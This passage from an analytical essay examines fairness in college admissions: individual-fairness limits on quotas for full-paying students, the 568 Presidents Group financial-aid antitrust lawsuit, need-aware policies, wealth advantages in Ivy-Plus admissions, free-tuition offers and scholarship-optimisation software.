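At least one of them must have a chance of 1/5 or less, although an equally able payer is certain to get in. The distance between these two applicants is 0, but their chances differ by at least 0.8. Dwork and Ilvento use this example, with a general n, to show that the constrained problem sometimes has no fair solution. The argument depends only on the numbers of people and places, so a better selection procedure would not help. Without the quota, a lottery would give each of the 600 applicants a chance of 1/3.

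### The largest fair quota

Real applicants rarely have exact equals, so Dwork and Ilvento use a looser comparison. They call B *γ-equivalent* to A if one can match each member of B with a member of A at distance γ or less, so that every member of A has the same number of matches. In the example above, γ is 0 and each payer has five matches. If the numbers do not divide evenly, one can count every applicant several times until they do.

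Some members of B may resemble the payers more closely than others. In that case, split B into parts, where part i makes up a share β_i of B and is γ_i-equivalent to A. Let Γ be the weighted average distance, β_1γ_1 + β_2γ_2 + … over all the parts. The theorem is that no individually fair selection exists if

pn/|A| − (1 − p)n/|B| > Γ.

The left side is the smallest difference in average chances that the quota allows. At least pn of the places go to payers, so their average chance is at least pn/|A|. At most (1 − p)n places are left for the others, so their average chance is at most (1 − p)n/|B|.

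Γ is the largest difference in average chances that fairness allows. Under a fair selection, each person in part i has a chance at most γ_i below that of the payer they are matched with. Every payer has the same number of matches in that part, so averaging over the part counts all payers equally, and the part's average chance is at most γ_i below the payers' average. Averaging over the parts with weights β_i then shows that B's average chance is at most Γ below A's. If the quota requires a larger difference, no selection can satisfy both fairness and the quota.

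Dwork and Ilvento's statement of the theorem has a plus sign where their proof requires a minus. The printed condition is (1 − p)n/|B| < pn/|A| + Γ. If the quota equals the payers' share of the pool, the two fractions are equal, so the printed condition holds whenever Γ is above zero. It would then rule out a selection that gives everyone the same chance, even though such a selection is obviously fair.

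Solving the correct inequality for p gives a ceiling on the quota:

p ≤ |A| / (|A| + |B|) × (1 + Γ|B|/n).

The first factor is the payers' share of all applicants. If payers and non-payers are equally able, Γ is 0, and a fair quota cannot exceed that share. In the example above, payers were one sixth of the pool, but the college wanted them to be half of the class. Differences in ability loosen the limit.

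Dwork and Ilvento illustrate this with a university that has 100 applicants who can pay, 1,000 who cannot, and 550 places. Of the 1,000, 10 per cent are 0-equivalent to the payers, 50 per cent are 0.1-equivalent and 40 per cent are 0.25-equivalent, so the average distance is 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.15. Payers make up 9.1 per cent of the applicants and can make up at most 700/6,050, or about 11.6 per cent, of the class. At that maximum, ignoring rounding, 63.6 payers get in, so their average chance of admission is 0.636. The average chance for the others is 0.486, exactly 0.15 lower.

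They contrast this with a university that must have 25 per cent payers to meet its budget. But a quarter of 550 is 137.5, and only 100 payers applied, so that university could not meet its quota even if it ignored fairness. A quota of 15 per cent illustrates the conflict better because it requires 82.5 payers, fewer than the number who applied. The payers' average chance of admission would then be 0.825 and the other applicants' would be 0.4675. The difference of 0.3575 is more than twice what fairness allows.

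The ceiling can be too high, because distances don't show which students are better. If the others are 0.15 away from the payers because they are *stronger* students, the theorem still allows the college to favour the payers by 0.15. A college that cares about merit would want a much lower ceiling in that case.

A quota below the ceiling may still be impossible to meet fairly. With the same applicants but only 55 places, the ceiling rises to 33.9 per cent, so the theorem does not rule out a quota of 30 per cent. That quota reserves 16.5 places for payers, giving them an average chance of 0.165, and leaves 38.5 places for everyone else. But the 100 people who are interchangeable with payers must also average at least 0.165, which takes 16.5 places, and the 500 at distance 0.1 must average at least 0.065, which takes another 32.5. These two groups therefore need at least 49 places, more than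 the 38.5 available. The theorem does not rule out this quota because it allows the 400 people at distance 0.25 to average 0.25 below the payers, which would be a negative chance.

A college with an explicit metric can get an exact answer for its own applicants. Bairaktari and colleagues wrote the choice of the best fair class as a linear program that maximizes the expected total score within the limits on each pair's chances. Their program has no quota, but a college could add a constraint that the payers' chances sum to at least the required number of payers. If the program has no solution, no fair class meets the quota. If it has one, the college can run the draw by pairing payers with each other first, which keeps the number of payers admitted within one of its expected value and never below a whole-number quota. With 1,100 applicants, the program has to check about 600,000 pairs, which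 a computer can handle easily.

### What a college above the ceiling can do

The college could settle for fairness within each group. Dwork and Ilvento suggest running PermuteThenClassify twice, once for the payers' places and once for the rest. Two payers of similar ability then have similar chances, and so do two non-payers. They think this may be better than no fairness requirement. For example, it would stop the college from favouring a trustee's child over an equally able payer. But it doesn't guarantee similar chances for a payer and an equally able applicant who cannot pay, which is the guarantee non-payers would most want.

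A university could also relax the rule and state by how much. Bairaktari and colleagues define ε-individual fairness, in which two people's chances may differ by at most the distance between them plus a small ε. They use it to save work when applicants arrive one at a time, and suggest a value such as 0.01. For the university with the 15 per cent quota, ε would have to be at least 0.3575 − 0.15 = 0.2075. That is hard to call approximately fair, but it does measure how much unfairness the quota makes unavoidable.

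Alternatively, one could multiply every distance by the same factor, a relaxation that Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan use elsewhere. Here the factor would be 0.3575/0.15, or about 2.4. The two relaxations hurt different people. The table gives the chances if all payers are equally able and the others are weaker by exactly the distances above.

| Selection | 100 payers | 100 others at distance 0 | 500 at distance 0.1 | 400 at distance 0.25 |
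|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quota of 11.6%, fair | 0.636 | 0.636 | 0.536 | 0.386 |
| Quota of 15%, ε = 0.2075 | 0.825 | 0.618 | 0.518 | 0.368 |
| Quota of 15%, distances × 2.4 | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.587 | 0.229 |

Multiplying the distances protects non-payers who are just as good as payers, and puts the burden of the quota on the weakest applicants. It also breaks fairness among non-payers, since two who are 0.1 apart now have chances of admission 0.24 apart. Adding ε leaves the gaps among non-payers unchanged. This seems to me to describe the problem better, because a shortage of payers gives us no new information about how two non-payers compare.

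The college could also look for more payers. With 134 payers instead of 100, and the same 1,000 others, the theorem would no longer rule out a quota of 15 per cent, provided that the larger group of payers resembled the others as closely as before. The payers' average chance would fall to 0.616, which is within 0.15 of the non-payers' 0.4675. But the non-payers' chance would not change, so the college would have removed the unfairness by lowering the payers' chance, without admitting any more students who can't pay. If the new payers were much weaker than everyone else, the average distance would grow and the theorem would allow an even larger gap in their favour.

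More aid helps the applicants who cannot pay. If a donor covered about 19 tuitions a year, the college would need only 63.6 payers instead of 82.5, which is just within the ceiling, and it could give the freed places to people who cannot pay. The donor could also promise full scholarships to 31 of the 1,000 non-payers before admission, so that they count as payers. With 131 payers and 969 others, the difference in average chances is 0.147, again just within the limit if the distances stay the same. Only about 63 per cent of the scholarship holders would get in, so the donor would pay roughly 20 tuitions. The two gifts cost about the same, but the general gift improves the chances of all 1,000 non-payers, while the scholarships help 31 particular people.

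### Quotas in later research

Most later work on fair cohorts leaves quotas out or gives up strict individual fairness to meet them. Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan came closest to keeping both. They noted that a college would not want a class that is 90 per cent athletes one year and has hardly any the next, so they let it list acceptable classes and choose among them. They proved that a fair choice exists if two conditions hold. First, for any two applicants, the shares of acceptable classes that include each of them must differ by no more than the distance between the applicants. Second, some of the acceptable classes must together include every applicant exactly once.

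The second condition excludes the quotas that make equal chances impossible. The university's 1,100 applicants would divide into two classes of 550. If each class had to contain 15 per cent payers, the two would need 165 payers, but there are only 100. In general, classes that divide up the pool cannot all have a larger share of payers than the pool does. When the quota is no larger than that share, a lottery that reserves places for payers can already give everyone an equal chance.

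Yiepnou and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Sequential Cohort Selection under Uncertainty*, study university admissions but replace a fixed number of places with a penalty for each student admitted. They look for the policy with the highest expected grades minus this penalty, and measure group fairness only afterwards. A college could adapt this by setting a higher penalty for students who need aid. It would then have no quota to meet, but the size of the penalty would determine how much lower these students' chances of admission were, and nothing would limit the gap in chances between two equally able applicants.

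Citizens' assemblies, in which randomly chosen residents discuss a policy question, have the most practical experience with quotas. Organisers invite thousands of people and choose the panel from those who volunteer. Graduates volunteer more often than others, so organisers set quotas for attributes such as education, age and sex to make the panel resemble the population. All volunteers are equally qualified, so the distance between any two is 0. But as *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025) notes, they can't all have exactly equal chances of being chosen, because the quotas have to correct a skewed pool.

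*Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) therefore presents an algorithm, LEXIMIN, that makes volunteers' chances of selection as equal as the quotas permit. It raises the lowest chance as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on. To do this, it builds a small collection of panels that meet the quotas, assigns each a probability, and draws one. On data from ten real assemblies, the lowest chance under LEXIMIN was between 26 and 65 per cent of an equal share, with a median of 49 per cent. An older algorithm gave some volunteers almost no chance in nine of the ten. By June 2021, one organisation had used LEXIMIN for more than 40 panels.

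The university with the 15 per cent quota does very well by this measure, because non-payers get a chance of 0.4675, which is 93.5 per cent of the equal share of 0.5. But the measure depends only on the lowest chance, so it ignores the payers' 0.825. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) describes the same problem in LEXIMIN, and the opposite problem in a rule that limits only the highest chance, which often leaves many people with no chance. If all the university's applicants were equally able, LEXIMIN would give every non-payer a chance of 0.4675. A rule that limits only the highest chance would cap everyone at 0.825 but could leave some non-payers with no chance, because it would not settle how they share their places.

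A college might also set quotas for engineers, athletes and each region of the country, and overlapping quotas make it hard to find any class that meets them all. de Azevedo and Gölz (2026) point out in *Maximally Random Sortition* that this problem is computationally intractable in general, even with only three attributes. Their method draws uniformly from all panels that meet the quotas, and it worked on 78 of 86 real selection problems. This is equivalent to drawing panels at random until one meets the quotas, which is easy to explain to the public. A second version accepts a target chance of selection for each person, so a college could first calculate the fairest chances its quotas allow and then use this version to draw the class.

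The mathematics of assembly quotas applies to college admissions better than the justification does. An assembly uses quotas to make its panel resemble the population, so they give better odds to people from groups that seldom volunteer. A quota for students who pay full tuition favors applicants with money and makes the class less representative of the applicants.

García-Soriano and Bonchi (2021), in *Maxmin-Fair Ranking*, address the question of who should lose out once a college has accepted a quota. In their main example, a ranking of eight people must include enough women near the top. The best single ranking pushes one man down two positions, while a lottery over four rankings limits the expected loss to three quarters of a position for each of the four men. Suppose the university's 550 strongest applicants include 50 payers and it needs 83. Dropping the 33 weakest non-payers puts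 the whole burden on them. A lottery of this kind would instead give each of the 500 non-payers a 6.6 per cent risk of losing their place. The same number would still lose out, and the lottery starts from a strict ranking with a sharp cutoff, which individual fairness usually forbids. But García-Soriano and Bonchi also propose publishing the whole lottery before the draw, which would show each applicant how much the quota had reduced their chance of admission.

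## Need-blind promises and the 568 Presidents Group lawsuit

Many American colleges promise need-blind admissions, meaning that an applicant's ability to pay plays no part in the decision. Between 1994 and 2022, federal law let colleges cooperate on financial aid only if they admitted all their students this way. A lawsuit in Chicago accuses 17 universities of cooperating without meeting that condition.

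### The Overlap meetings and Section 568

Starting in 1958, the eight Ivy League universities and MIT agreed on common terms for financial aid. Beecher Local's *Elite private colleges can’t cap off price-fixing collusion class action* (2026) recounts that the schools met every year to decide how much a family should contribute when more than one of them had admitted the same student. They also agreed not to give merit scholarships. Students with several offers got "essentially the same financial aid award" from each school, according to congressional research cited in CBS News' *Federal lawsuit accuses 16 elite universities of fixing prices*, so they could not use one offer to bargain for a better one.

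In 1991 the Justice Department sued all nine under the Sherman Act, the 1890 law against agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The Ivy League universities signed a consent decree that limited their cooperation, but MIT went to trial. It argued that financial aid was charity, which antitrust law does not cover, and that the agreement helped poor students. Aid budgets are limited, so colleges that bid against each other for the strongest applicants spend money on students who could have attended anyway and have less for students who could not. MIT said that agreeing not to bid allowed the colleges to afford to admit students without regard to need and then meet their full need.

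In 1992 a trial court ruled against MIT in a federal antitrust case over its agreement with other colleges on financial aid. A year later an appeals court rejected MIT's argument that its aid was charity and therefore exempt from antitrust law, but told the trial court to weigh the social benefits MIT had claimed. The Justice Department and MIT settled before that could happen.

Congress wrote much of MIT's reasoning into Section 568 of the Improving America's Schools Act of 1994. Colleges could agree to award aid only for need and to use common principles for measuring it. Aid officers had to be free to judge each applicant for themselves, and colleges could no longer agree on a particular student's award, as they had at the Overlap meetings. In return, every college in the agreement had to admit all its students need-blind. Judge Matthew Kennelly's opinion of September 2025, attached to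 Team Schierl Companies' *Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2025), quotes the definition of need-blind as "without regard to the financial circumstances of the student involved or the student's ...".

Several private universities formed the 568 Presidents Group in 1998 to use this exemption, and developed a shared formula for what a family could afford. In 2006, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, compared colleges that used the exemption with similar colleges that did not, and found no significant effect on affordability or enrolment. But the formula was only a few years old at the time. The exemption expired on 30 September 2022, according to the law firm Perkins Coie, and the group disbanded that autumn.

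### What the plaintiffs said broke the promise

Five former students sued 16 universities in January 2022, and the suit soon covered 17. They alleged that the shared formula had reduced competition and made students on aid pay more. They also argued that the exemption did not apply because nine of the universities were not really need-blind. ABA Journal's *Elite universities violated antitrust law in financial aid collaboration, lawsuit claims* lists the nine as Columbia, Dartmouth, Duke, Georgetown, MIT, Northwestern, Notre Dame, Penn and Vanderbilt.

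Some of the allegations concern applicants on waiting lists. According to the complaint, as CBS News reported it, Penn's admissions officials had said they considered these applicants' finances, and Vanderbilt's website described the university as "need aware" when considering them. A former Vanderbilt admissions director later testified that not needing aid sometimes gave a student an edge there. A college has the strongest reason to prefer applicants who can pay when it turns to its waiting list, because most admitted students have replied by then and it knows how much of its aid budget is left.

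The plaintiffs also objected to "enrollment management" at Dartmouth and Notre Dame, which they described as a formula for how many students on aid a college could admit within its budget. If that description is right, the colleges had a quota for students who can pay, and Dwork and Ilvento's theorem on quotas applies.

Other allegations were about donors. NAICU's *Students Overpaid Elite Colleges $685 Million, ‘Price-Fixing’ Suit Says* (2024) describes how Georgetown's president drew up a list of about 80 applicants each year, often under the heading "Please Admit". Nearly all of them got in. He worked from a tracking list that often recorded parents' wealth and past donations, but not applicants' transcripts, recommendations or essays.

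MIT admitted four of the six applicants recommended by the chairman of its board. The dean of admissions wrote in a 2018 email, quoted in Fortune's *Leaked university emails show ivy leagues accepted wealthy students* (2024), that two of the four were people "we would really not have otherwise admitted". A Notre Dame official wrote in 2012 that the year's special-interest admissions included 38 applicants with a "very low" academic rating. According to the plaintiffs' figures in Fox Business' *Lawsuit reveals how colleges really talk about rich applicants*, Notre Dame admitted 86 applicants connected to large donors in 2020, about 4 per cent of the class, and 76 per cent of them, or about 65, needed special consideration.

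Favouring donors' children differs from rejecting people who need aid, since an admissions office could give 65 places to rich families without opening any aid forms. But Section 568 required colleges to disregard a family's "financial circumstances", which seems to cover great wealth as well as need. The two practices also have a similar effect, because in a class of fixed size each place given to a donor's child is denied to someone else. The loss is hard to see because it is spread across many applicants. Sharing 65 places among 10,000 other applicants would raise each one's chance of admission by only 0.65 of a percentage point. Individual fairness instead concerns the difference between the admission probabilities of a donor's child and an equally able applicant, which may be close to 1.

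In July 2022 the Justice Department supported the plaintiffs on the meaning of "need-blind". The Dartmouth's *US Department of Justice files statement of interest supporting plaintiffs* (2022) reports that the department said a college must be need-blind in admitting "all students", whenever it admits them. That includes waitlisted and transfer students, the department said, according to The Brown Daily Herald's *Financial aid antitrust lawsuit can move ahead, judge says* (2022). In a brief quoted by Inside Higher Ed, it also argued that the antitrust exemption does not cover an agreement between need-blind colleges and colleges that are not.

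Kennelly agreed and refused to dismiss the case, saying that "the exemption protects agreements, not individual universities". A university that ignored money in all its own decisions could therefore lose its protection because another member considered money when admitting students from its waiting list. This gave the members a good reason to check on one another.

### What the universities answered

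MIT said it had no history of favouring wealth. Its spokesperson said the plaintiffs had spent years searching through millions of documents and could cite only one instance, involving two applicants, in which a board member's recommendation helped sway decisions. Penn denied favouring the families of donors and called the case an attempt to embarrass it over matters unrelated to the lawsuit.

Notre Dame replied that every student it admitted was "fully qualified and ready to succeed". According to the filing described in The Georgetown Voice's *Please admit* (2024), Georgetown's president had made a similar point in a 2015 speech, saying that the university had "never met a marginal child of a big donor". Even if both statements are true, they do not answer the complaint. A selective college turns away many applicants who could do the work, and the fact that a donor's child is qualified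 doesn't explain why that child got a place ahead of them.

The universities denied that they had coordinated on price in the way the plaintiffs claimed. The Association of American Universities (2026), whose members include four of the five remaining defendants, told the appeals court that leading universities run their aid programmes in widely varying ways. Some gave a student only grants, for example, while others included loans. The association also argued that many students in the class had lost nothing and that some had directly benefited from the shared guidelines. A common formula can benefit some students, because it raises the award at a college that would have offered less, but it also lowers the award at one that would have offered more.

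In January 2026, Kennelly refused to decide the case without a trial. *Henry, et al. v. Brown University, et al* (2026), a statement from Berger Montague, one of the plaintiffs' law firms, quotes him as writing that a jury could find that the group created its approach "at least in part to avoid bidding wars". But he also held that a jury must look at the actual effects, because the agreement might have had purposes other than suppressing competition. He rejected the accusation that the universities had deliberately misled students, writing that the universities "may well have been unaware whether their agreement in fact harmed students".

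MIT had defended the same aim, avoiding bidding wars, in the 1990s. Much of the dispute is about whether the colleges spent what they saved on students with greater need, as Congress hoped, or kept it at the expense of students on aid. The plaintiffs' economist, Hal Singer, estimated that the agreement led the colleges to overcharge students by $685 million, an average of about $3,100 for each of the roughly 220,000 people in the class.

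The lawsuit can compensate only some of the people its evidence is about. The proposed class consisted of students who enrolled, received need-based aid and still had something to pay. An applicant who lost a place to a donor's child, or stayed on a waiting list because they needed aid, gets nothing. Need-blindness matters to the case because breaking the promise removes an antitrust exemption, but the plaintiffs seek damages for the price they paid. In August 2026 the universities asked the court to keep the evidence of wealth bias from the jury, arguing that it would only serve to "dirty" them, according to Law360's *Henry et al v. Brown University et al* (2026).

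### Settlements and the remaining defendants

Twelve of the 17 universities have settled for a total of about $319 million, and all of them deny wrongdoing. WHYY's *2 more universities to pay $35.2M to settle allegations* lists the amounts for eleven, and the University of Chicago paid the rest.

| University | Settlement (millions of dollars) |
|---|---|
| Vanderbilt | 55 |
| Northwestern | 43.5 |
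| Dartmouth | 33.75 |
| Rice | 33.75 |
| Columbia | 24 |
| Duke | 24 |
| Brown | 19.5 |
| Emory | 18.5 |
| Johns Hopkins | 18.5 |
| Yale | 18.5 |
| California Institute of Technology | 16.7 |
| University of Chicago | 13.5 |

Kennelly ordered the first payments to students in July 2026. One recent Cornell graduate received $3,500, according to The Cornell Daily Sun's *Payments Go Out in Financial Aid Price-Fixing Suit* (2026), although Cornell has not settled. The fund covers students from every university in the case because antitrust law makes each member of a conspiracy liable for all the harm.

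Cornell, Georgetown, MIT, Notre Dame and Penn are still fighting the lawsuit. In June 2026 Kennelly let it proceed as a class action, which raised their potential liability from $100,000 to at least $1.7 billion, Higher Ed Dive reported. The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Litigation drags on in $2 billion price-fixing lawsuit against Penn* (2026) gives a figure of about $2 billion. The two figures probably differ because only the lower one subtracts the settlements. Antitrust law triples damages, so $685 million in damages becomes $2.06 billion, or $1.74 billion after the settlements.

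In August 2026 the Seventh Circuit allowed the five universities to challenge the class action, but only on whether Kennelly had examined the expert testimony closely enough. The universities say that Singer's model counts students who paid no tuition as overcharged, and that its estimates for the same student vary wildly from year to year. The trial was due to begin in November, but Kennelly postponed it until the appeals court finishes its review, according to Law360's *Ill. Aid-Fixing Trial Delayed As 7th Circ. Review Proceeds*. If the universities win the appeal, they could face a much smaller case.

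A separate lawsuit concerns early decision, under which applicants promise to attend a college if it admits them. Applicants who make this promise cannot compare aid offers, so the promise is easier to make for those who don't need aid. Another federal judge ruled in August 2026 that the case could proceed against 32 institutions.

### How need-aware colleges work

Many colleges do not promise to ignore need. In a common version of need-aware admission, the office first reads applications without looking at finances and keeps a running total of the aid its choices will require. Once the total reaches the budget, the office considers ability to pay when filling the remaining places. Wesleyan University adopted such a policy in 2012 and expected to stay need-blind for about 90 per cent of each class. Jonathan Glater reported in *College in Need Closes a Door to Needy Students* that Reed College's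 admissions office, just before sending out offers in 2009, replaced more than 100 applicants on its list who needed aid with applicants who could pay in full.

Considering ability to pay only for the last part of the class reduces the effect on the class as a whole, but not on the applicants competing for those places. Suppose a college has filled 900 of its 1,000 places need-blind and spent its aid budget. It has 400 equally strong applicants left for the last 100 places, and 100 of them can pay in full. If the college takes those 100, their chance of admission is 1 and the chance for the other 300 is 0. The distance between any two of the 400 is 0, so this difference in their chances is the largest possible violation of individual fairness, even though the college can truthfully say it filled 90 per cent of its places need-blind. A lottery would give each of the 400 a chance of 0.25.

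Need-aware colleges reply that they can then meet the full need of everyone they admit. This defence has some merit. Suppose the college holds the lottery but has no more money for aid. On average it admits 25 applicants who can pay and 75 who can't. If those 75 can't find the money elsewhere, they don't come, and the college fills their places from the other applicants who can pay. Need-blind admission has then given 75 people offers they couldn't use, but the same 100 people attend as under the need-aware policy, so the outcome metric, which measures attendance, is unchanged.

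The reply assumes that the aid budget for the first 900 is untouchable. Suppose 450 of them receive an average of $50,000, for a total of $22.5 million. The lottery would add 75 students with the same average need, leaving the college $3.75 million short. It could divide the existing money among all 525, who would then receive an average of about $42,900, roughly $7,100 less than they need. Some could borrow or earn the difference, and others would have to give up their places. The college must either leave many students slightly short or exclude a few entirely, and a promise to meet full need commits it to the second option, which favours those already admitted.

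A need-aware college is at least open about using ability to pay. It could also publish how many applicants it passed over for lack of money and how much admitting them would have cost. People could judge its fairness better from those figures than from the label. A college can also be formally need-blind because it budgets for a certain mix of families and recruits mainly at schools where most parents can pay.

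### Admission rates at equal test scores

In *Diversifying Society's Leaders?*, Raj Chetty, David Deming and John Friedman (2023) measured how much parental income affects admission to colleges that mostly call themselves need-blind. They linked income tax records to students' SAT and ACT scores and to the internal admissions records of several private and public colleges, so they could compare applicants with the same test scores but different parental incomes. They focused mainly on the "Ivy-Plus" colleges, which are the eight Ivy League universities plus Chicago, Duke, MIT and Stanford.

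Children from the richest 1 per cent of families, with incomes above about $611,000, were more than twice as likely to attend one of these colleges as middle-class children with comparable test scores. Two thirds of this gap arose because the colleges admitted rich applicants at higher rates, and the rest came from differences in who applied and who accepted an offer. Applicants from the top 1 per cent were about a third more likely to get in than the average applicant with the same score, and those from the top 0.1 per cent were more than twice as likely. Rich applicants had no such advantage at the leading public universities.

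The study traced the advantage in admission to three sources:

- Preference for the children of alumni accounted for 46 per cent.
- Higher ratings for non-academic qualities, such as extracurricular activities, accounted for 30 per cent. Applicants from private schools with affluent students tended to get these higher ratings.
- Recruitment of athletes, who come disproportionately from rich families, accounted for the other 24 per cent.

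An admissions officer can apply all three without seeing an aid form. Need-blind admission stops an applicant's need for aid from affecting the decision, but it leaves these other links between income and admission in place. If the shares can be multiplied, preference for alumni children alone explains about 31 per cent of the gap in attendance, nearly as much as all the differences in applying and enrolling combined.

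Chetty and colleagues found that academic ratings and test scores strongly predicted success after college, such as high earnings or a place at an elite graduate school. The three factors that favoured rich applicants did not, and some predicted slightly worse results. Children of alumni also had no comparable advantage at other Ivy-Plus colleges, which is hard to explain if they were simply better applicants. A college could argue that some of these factors are real qualifications, since an orchestra needs an oboist and test scores are not the only evidence of talent, but these findings give little support to that argument.

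This is strong evidence against treating having alumni parents as a sign of merit. It is weaker evidence against counting sport and music, which a college may value for reasons unrelated to later careers. Equal test scores also don't guarantee equal merit. If coaching raises rich applicants' scores above their real ability, the comparison understates their advantage.

A merit metric that excludes wealth must therefore also exclude, or at least justify, attributes that correlate with wealth, such as having alumni parents. Ending the preference for alumni children would require no changes to aid forms or software, but it might reduce donations, and a college that relies on donations to fund scholarships would then face its budget problem again.

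### Free tuition

Some colleges have put more money into aid and left their selection alone. The Association of American Universities said in June 2026 that dozens of its members had expanded grants for middle-class students in recent years. Many now advertise free tuition below a stated income, although the limits vary, as do the rules for housing, books and fees. Four of the richest universities made these offers to families with typical assets:

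| University | Announced | No tuition below | Parents pay nothing below | Earlier limit for paying nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | November 2024 | $200,000 | $100,000 | $75,000 |
| Harvard | March 2025 | $200,000 | $100,000 | $85,000 |
| Princeton | August 2025 | $250,000 | $150,000 | $100,000 |
| Yale | January 2026 | $200,000 | $100,000 | $75,000 |

Competition is probably one reason the offers spread. Once one university has advertised a limit of $200,000, a rival with a lower limit looks expensive. The offers also followed the end of the antitrust exemption, and the plaintiffs would predict that colleges would outbid each other after a price-fixing agreement ended. But the timing doesn't prove much, since politicians and parents were also pressing colleges over prices that had passed $80,000 a year.

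Another reason is that a simple promise is easier to understand than an aid formula. Dynarski, Libassi and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Closing the Gap* with high-achieving, low-income students in Michigan. They chose schools at random and sent these students a letter guaranteeing four years of free tuition at the University of Michigan if it admitted them. Nearly all of them would have qualified for that much aid anyway, so the letter mainly told them in advance what they would pay. Of those who got the letter, 68 per cent applied and 27 per cent enrolled, compared with 26 and 12 per cent of the others.

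Poor families may therefore benefit mainly from the certainty, because the richest colleges already charged them little or nothing. The new money goes mostly to families with incomes between about $100,000 and $250,000, above the American median of roughly $84,000. There is still a case for helping these families. They often earn too much to get a large grant and too little to pay $80,000 a year comfortably, and their children lack the advantages in admission that the top 1 per cent enjoy.

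Free tuition directly affects only the third of the attendance gap that comes from applying and enrolling, while the other two thirds arise in admission. If more middle-class students apply but the number of places and the preferences for alumni children and athletes stay the same, each middle-class applicant's chance of admission could even fall.

A more generous offer also doesn't always mean a larger budget. Suppose a need-aware college has $4 million a year to spend on aid for its entering class, and raises the average grant from $40,000 to $50,000 to fund a free-tuition promise. It can now support 80 students instead of 100, so 20 applicants who need aid lose their places to others who can pay. The college could advertise the same income limit if it had instead added $1 million to the budget and kept all 100. A family would need to know how many students on aid the college enrolled before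 and after the promise to tell which it had done.

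## Software that decides who gets how much scholarship money

Many American colleges vary their scholarships from student to student, using software that estimates how much money it will take to persuade each one to enroll. A free-tuition promise, by contrast, gives the same terms to every family below an income limit. Brookings' *Enrollment algorithms are contributing to the crises of higher education* estimated in 2021 that at least 700 institutions bought this kind of software. Colleges usually run it after deciding whom to admit, so they can admit students need-blind and still use it.

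### Prediction and optimisation

The college or its vendor first fits a model of who enrolled to the records of past applicants, including their grades, home addresses, financial aid forms and aid offers. Some colleges also include how many of the college's emails each applicant read. Staff can then enter different awards for a new student into the software and see the student's predicted chance of enrolling with each award.

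The next step is to choose the awards. Staff can try out different plans by hand, which Brookings found was still the more common method, or an optimisation program can compare thousands of them. If h(z, x) is the predicted chance that a student with record z enrols when offered award x, the program looks for the awards that

maximise h(z₁, x₁) + … + h(z_N, x_N), subject to x₁ + … + x_N ≤ B,

where B is the budget. A college that cares more about revenue can multiply each chance by the tuition left after the award. *JANOS* (2019), which presents a software package for such problems, uses an example with awards of up to $25,000 and a budget of $2,000 per admitted student. The record there contains only an SAT score and school grades, so the model has no information about what a family can pay.

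Suppose tuition is $40,000 and two admitted students, Ana and Ben, are equally qualified. Ana's family can pay only $20,000. Ben's family can pay everything, but a rival college has offered him a discount. The model predicts these chances of enrolling:

| Award | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| $5,000 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| $10,000 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| $20,000 | 0.85 | 0.65 |

If the college has $10,000 to offer, it can expect 0.50 students if Ana gets it all, 0.62 if they split it and 0.70 if Ben gets it all. To maximise enrolment, the program therefore gives everything to Ben, who could have attended without it. Maximising revenue leads to the same choice, because expected tuition is $22,000 if Ben gets the money and $18,000 if Ana does.

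Ana loses out because a small award doesn't make the college affordable for her. If the college had $20,000 to offer, the program would give her all of it, for an expected enrollment of 1.15 students. But if the college has admitted four students like Ben, the program would instead offer each of them $5,000, because that adds 0.8 of an expected student, while offering Ana $20,000 adds only 0.75.

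The model treats a student who cannot afford to attend the same as one who would rather go elsewhere, because both have a low chance of enrolling. If the outcome metric measures whether students are able to attend, only the first case is a fairness problem.

The choice of model can also favour undecided students. In a simple logistic regression, the method vendors mention most often, an extra dollar raises a student's chance p of enrolling by an amount proportional to p(1 − p). This product is 0.25 for a student with an even chance and 0.09 for one with a chance of 0.1, so the same dollar appears to raise the undecided student's chance nearly three times as much. The difference comes from the shape of the logistic curve, whether or not real students behave that way.

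### Effects measured after use

The best-documented deployment took place in 2018 at a large public university in Washington State. *Leveraging large-scale educational data to examine the freshman experience* (Aulck, 2019) describes the work, which Aulck, Dev Nambi and Jevin West published as a paper in 2020. The university used a merit scholarship to attract more students from other states, who pay higher tuition. Consultants had previously set the awards.

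The data covered 72,589 out-of-state applicants from 2014 to 2017, of whom 5,081 enrolled. The team trained seven classifiers to predict enrolment: gradient-boosted trees, random forests, bagged trees, a neural network, logistic regression, a support vector machine and a nearest-neighbour method. All were about 93 per cent accurate, which is about the same as predicting that nobody would enrol (92.8 per cent). A better measure is how often a model ranks a random applicant who enrolled above a random one who did not. The boosted trees did so about 85 per cent of the time, and the team chose them for the next step.

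To set the awards, the team sorted the 9,479 students admitted in 2017 into 20 equal groups by academic record. Everyone in a group would get the same award, and stronger groups could never get less than weaker ones, whatever their need. A *genetic algorithm*, a search method modelled on evolution, then looked for the best schedule of 20 awards:

1. Generate 1,000 random schedules.
2. Predict enrolment under each one, with a penalty for breaking the budget or other limits.
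3. Keep the best 10 per cent and make new schedules by swapping blocks of awards between them.
4. Change some awards at random, and repeat for 20 generations.

The university used the winning schedule for the class entering in 2018. The *yield*, the share of admitted students who enrolled, rose to 14.8 per cent from between 10 and 12 per cent in earlier years. This increase of at least 23.3 per cent brought in hundreds more students and millions of dollars in tuition. The schedule relied on small awards. After seeing early results, administrators halved the minimum award, creating a new tier worth 4 to 8 per cent of tuition.

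But there was no control group, so something else could have raised the yield that year. The model had predicted only 13.9 per cent, which means either it underestimated the effect of the awards or other causes helped. Aulck said answering the causal question would require a controlled experiment.

A follow-up in the same dissertation compared students just above and just below three of the cut-offs where the award increased. Only four of twelve estimates of the larger award's effect on enrolment were statistically significant, all at the two lower cut-offs. The results changed with the number of students included. Some estimates used only about 30 students on each side of the cut-off, so the study could easily have missed real effects. It also didn't test whether the new schedule as a whole was better than the consultants'.

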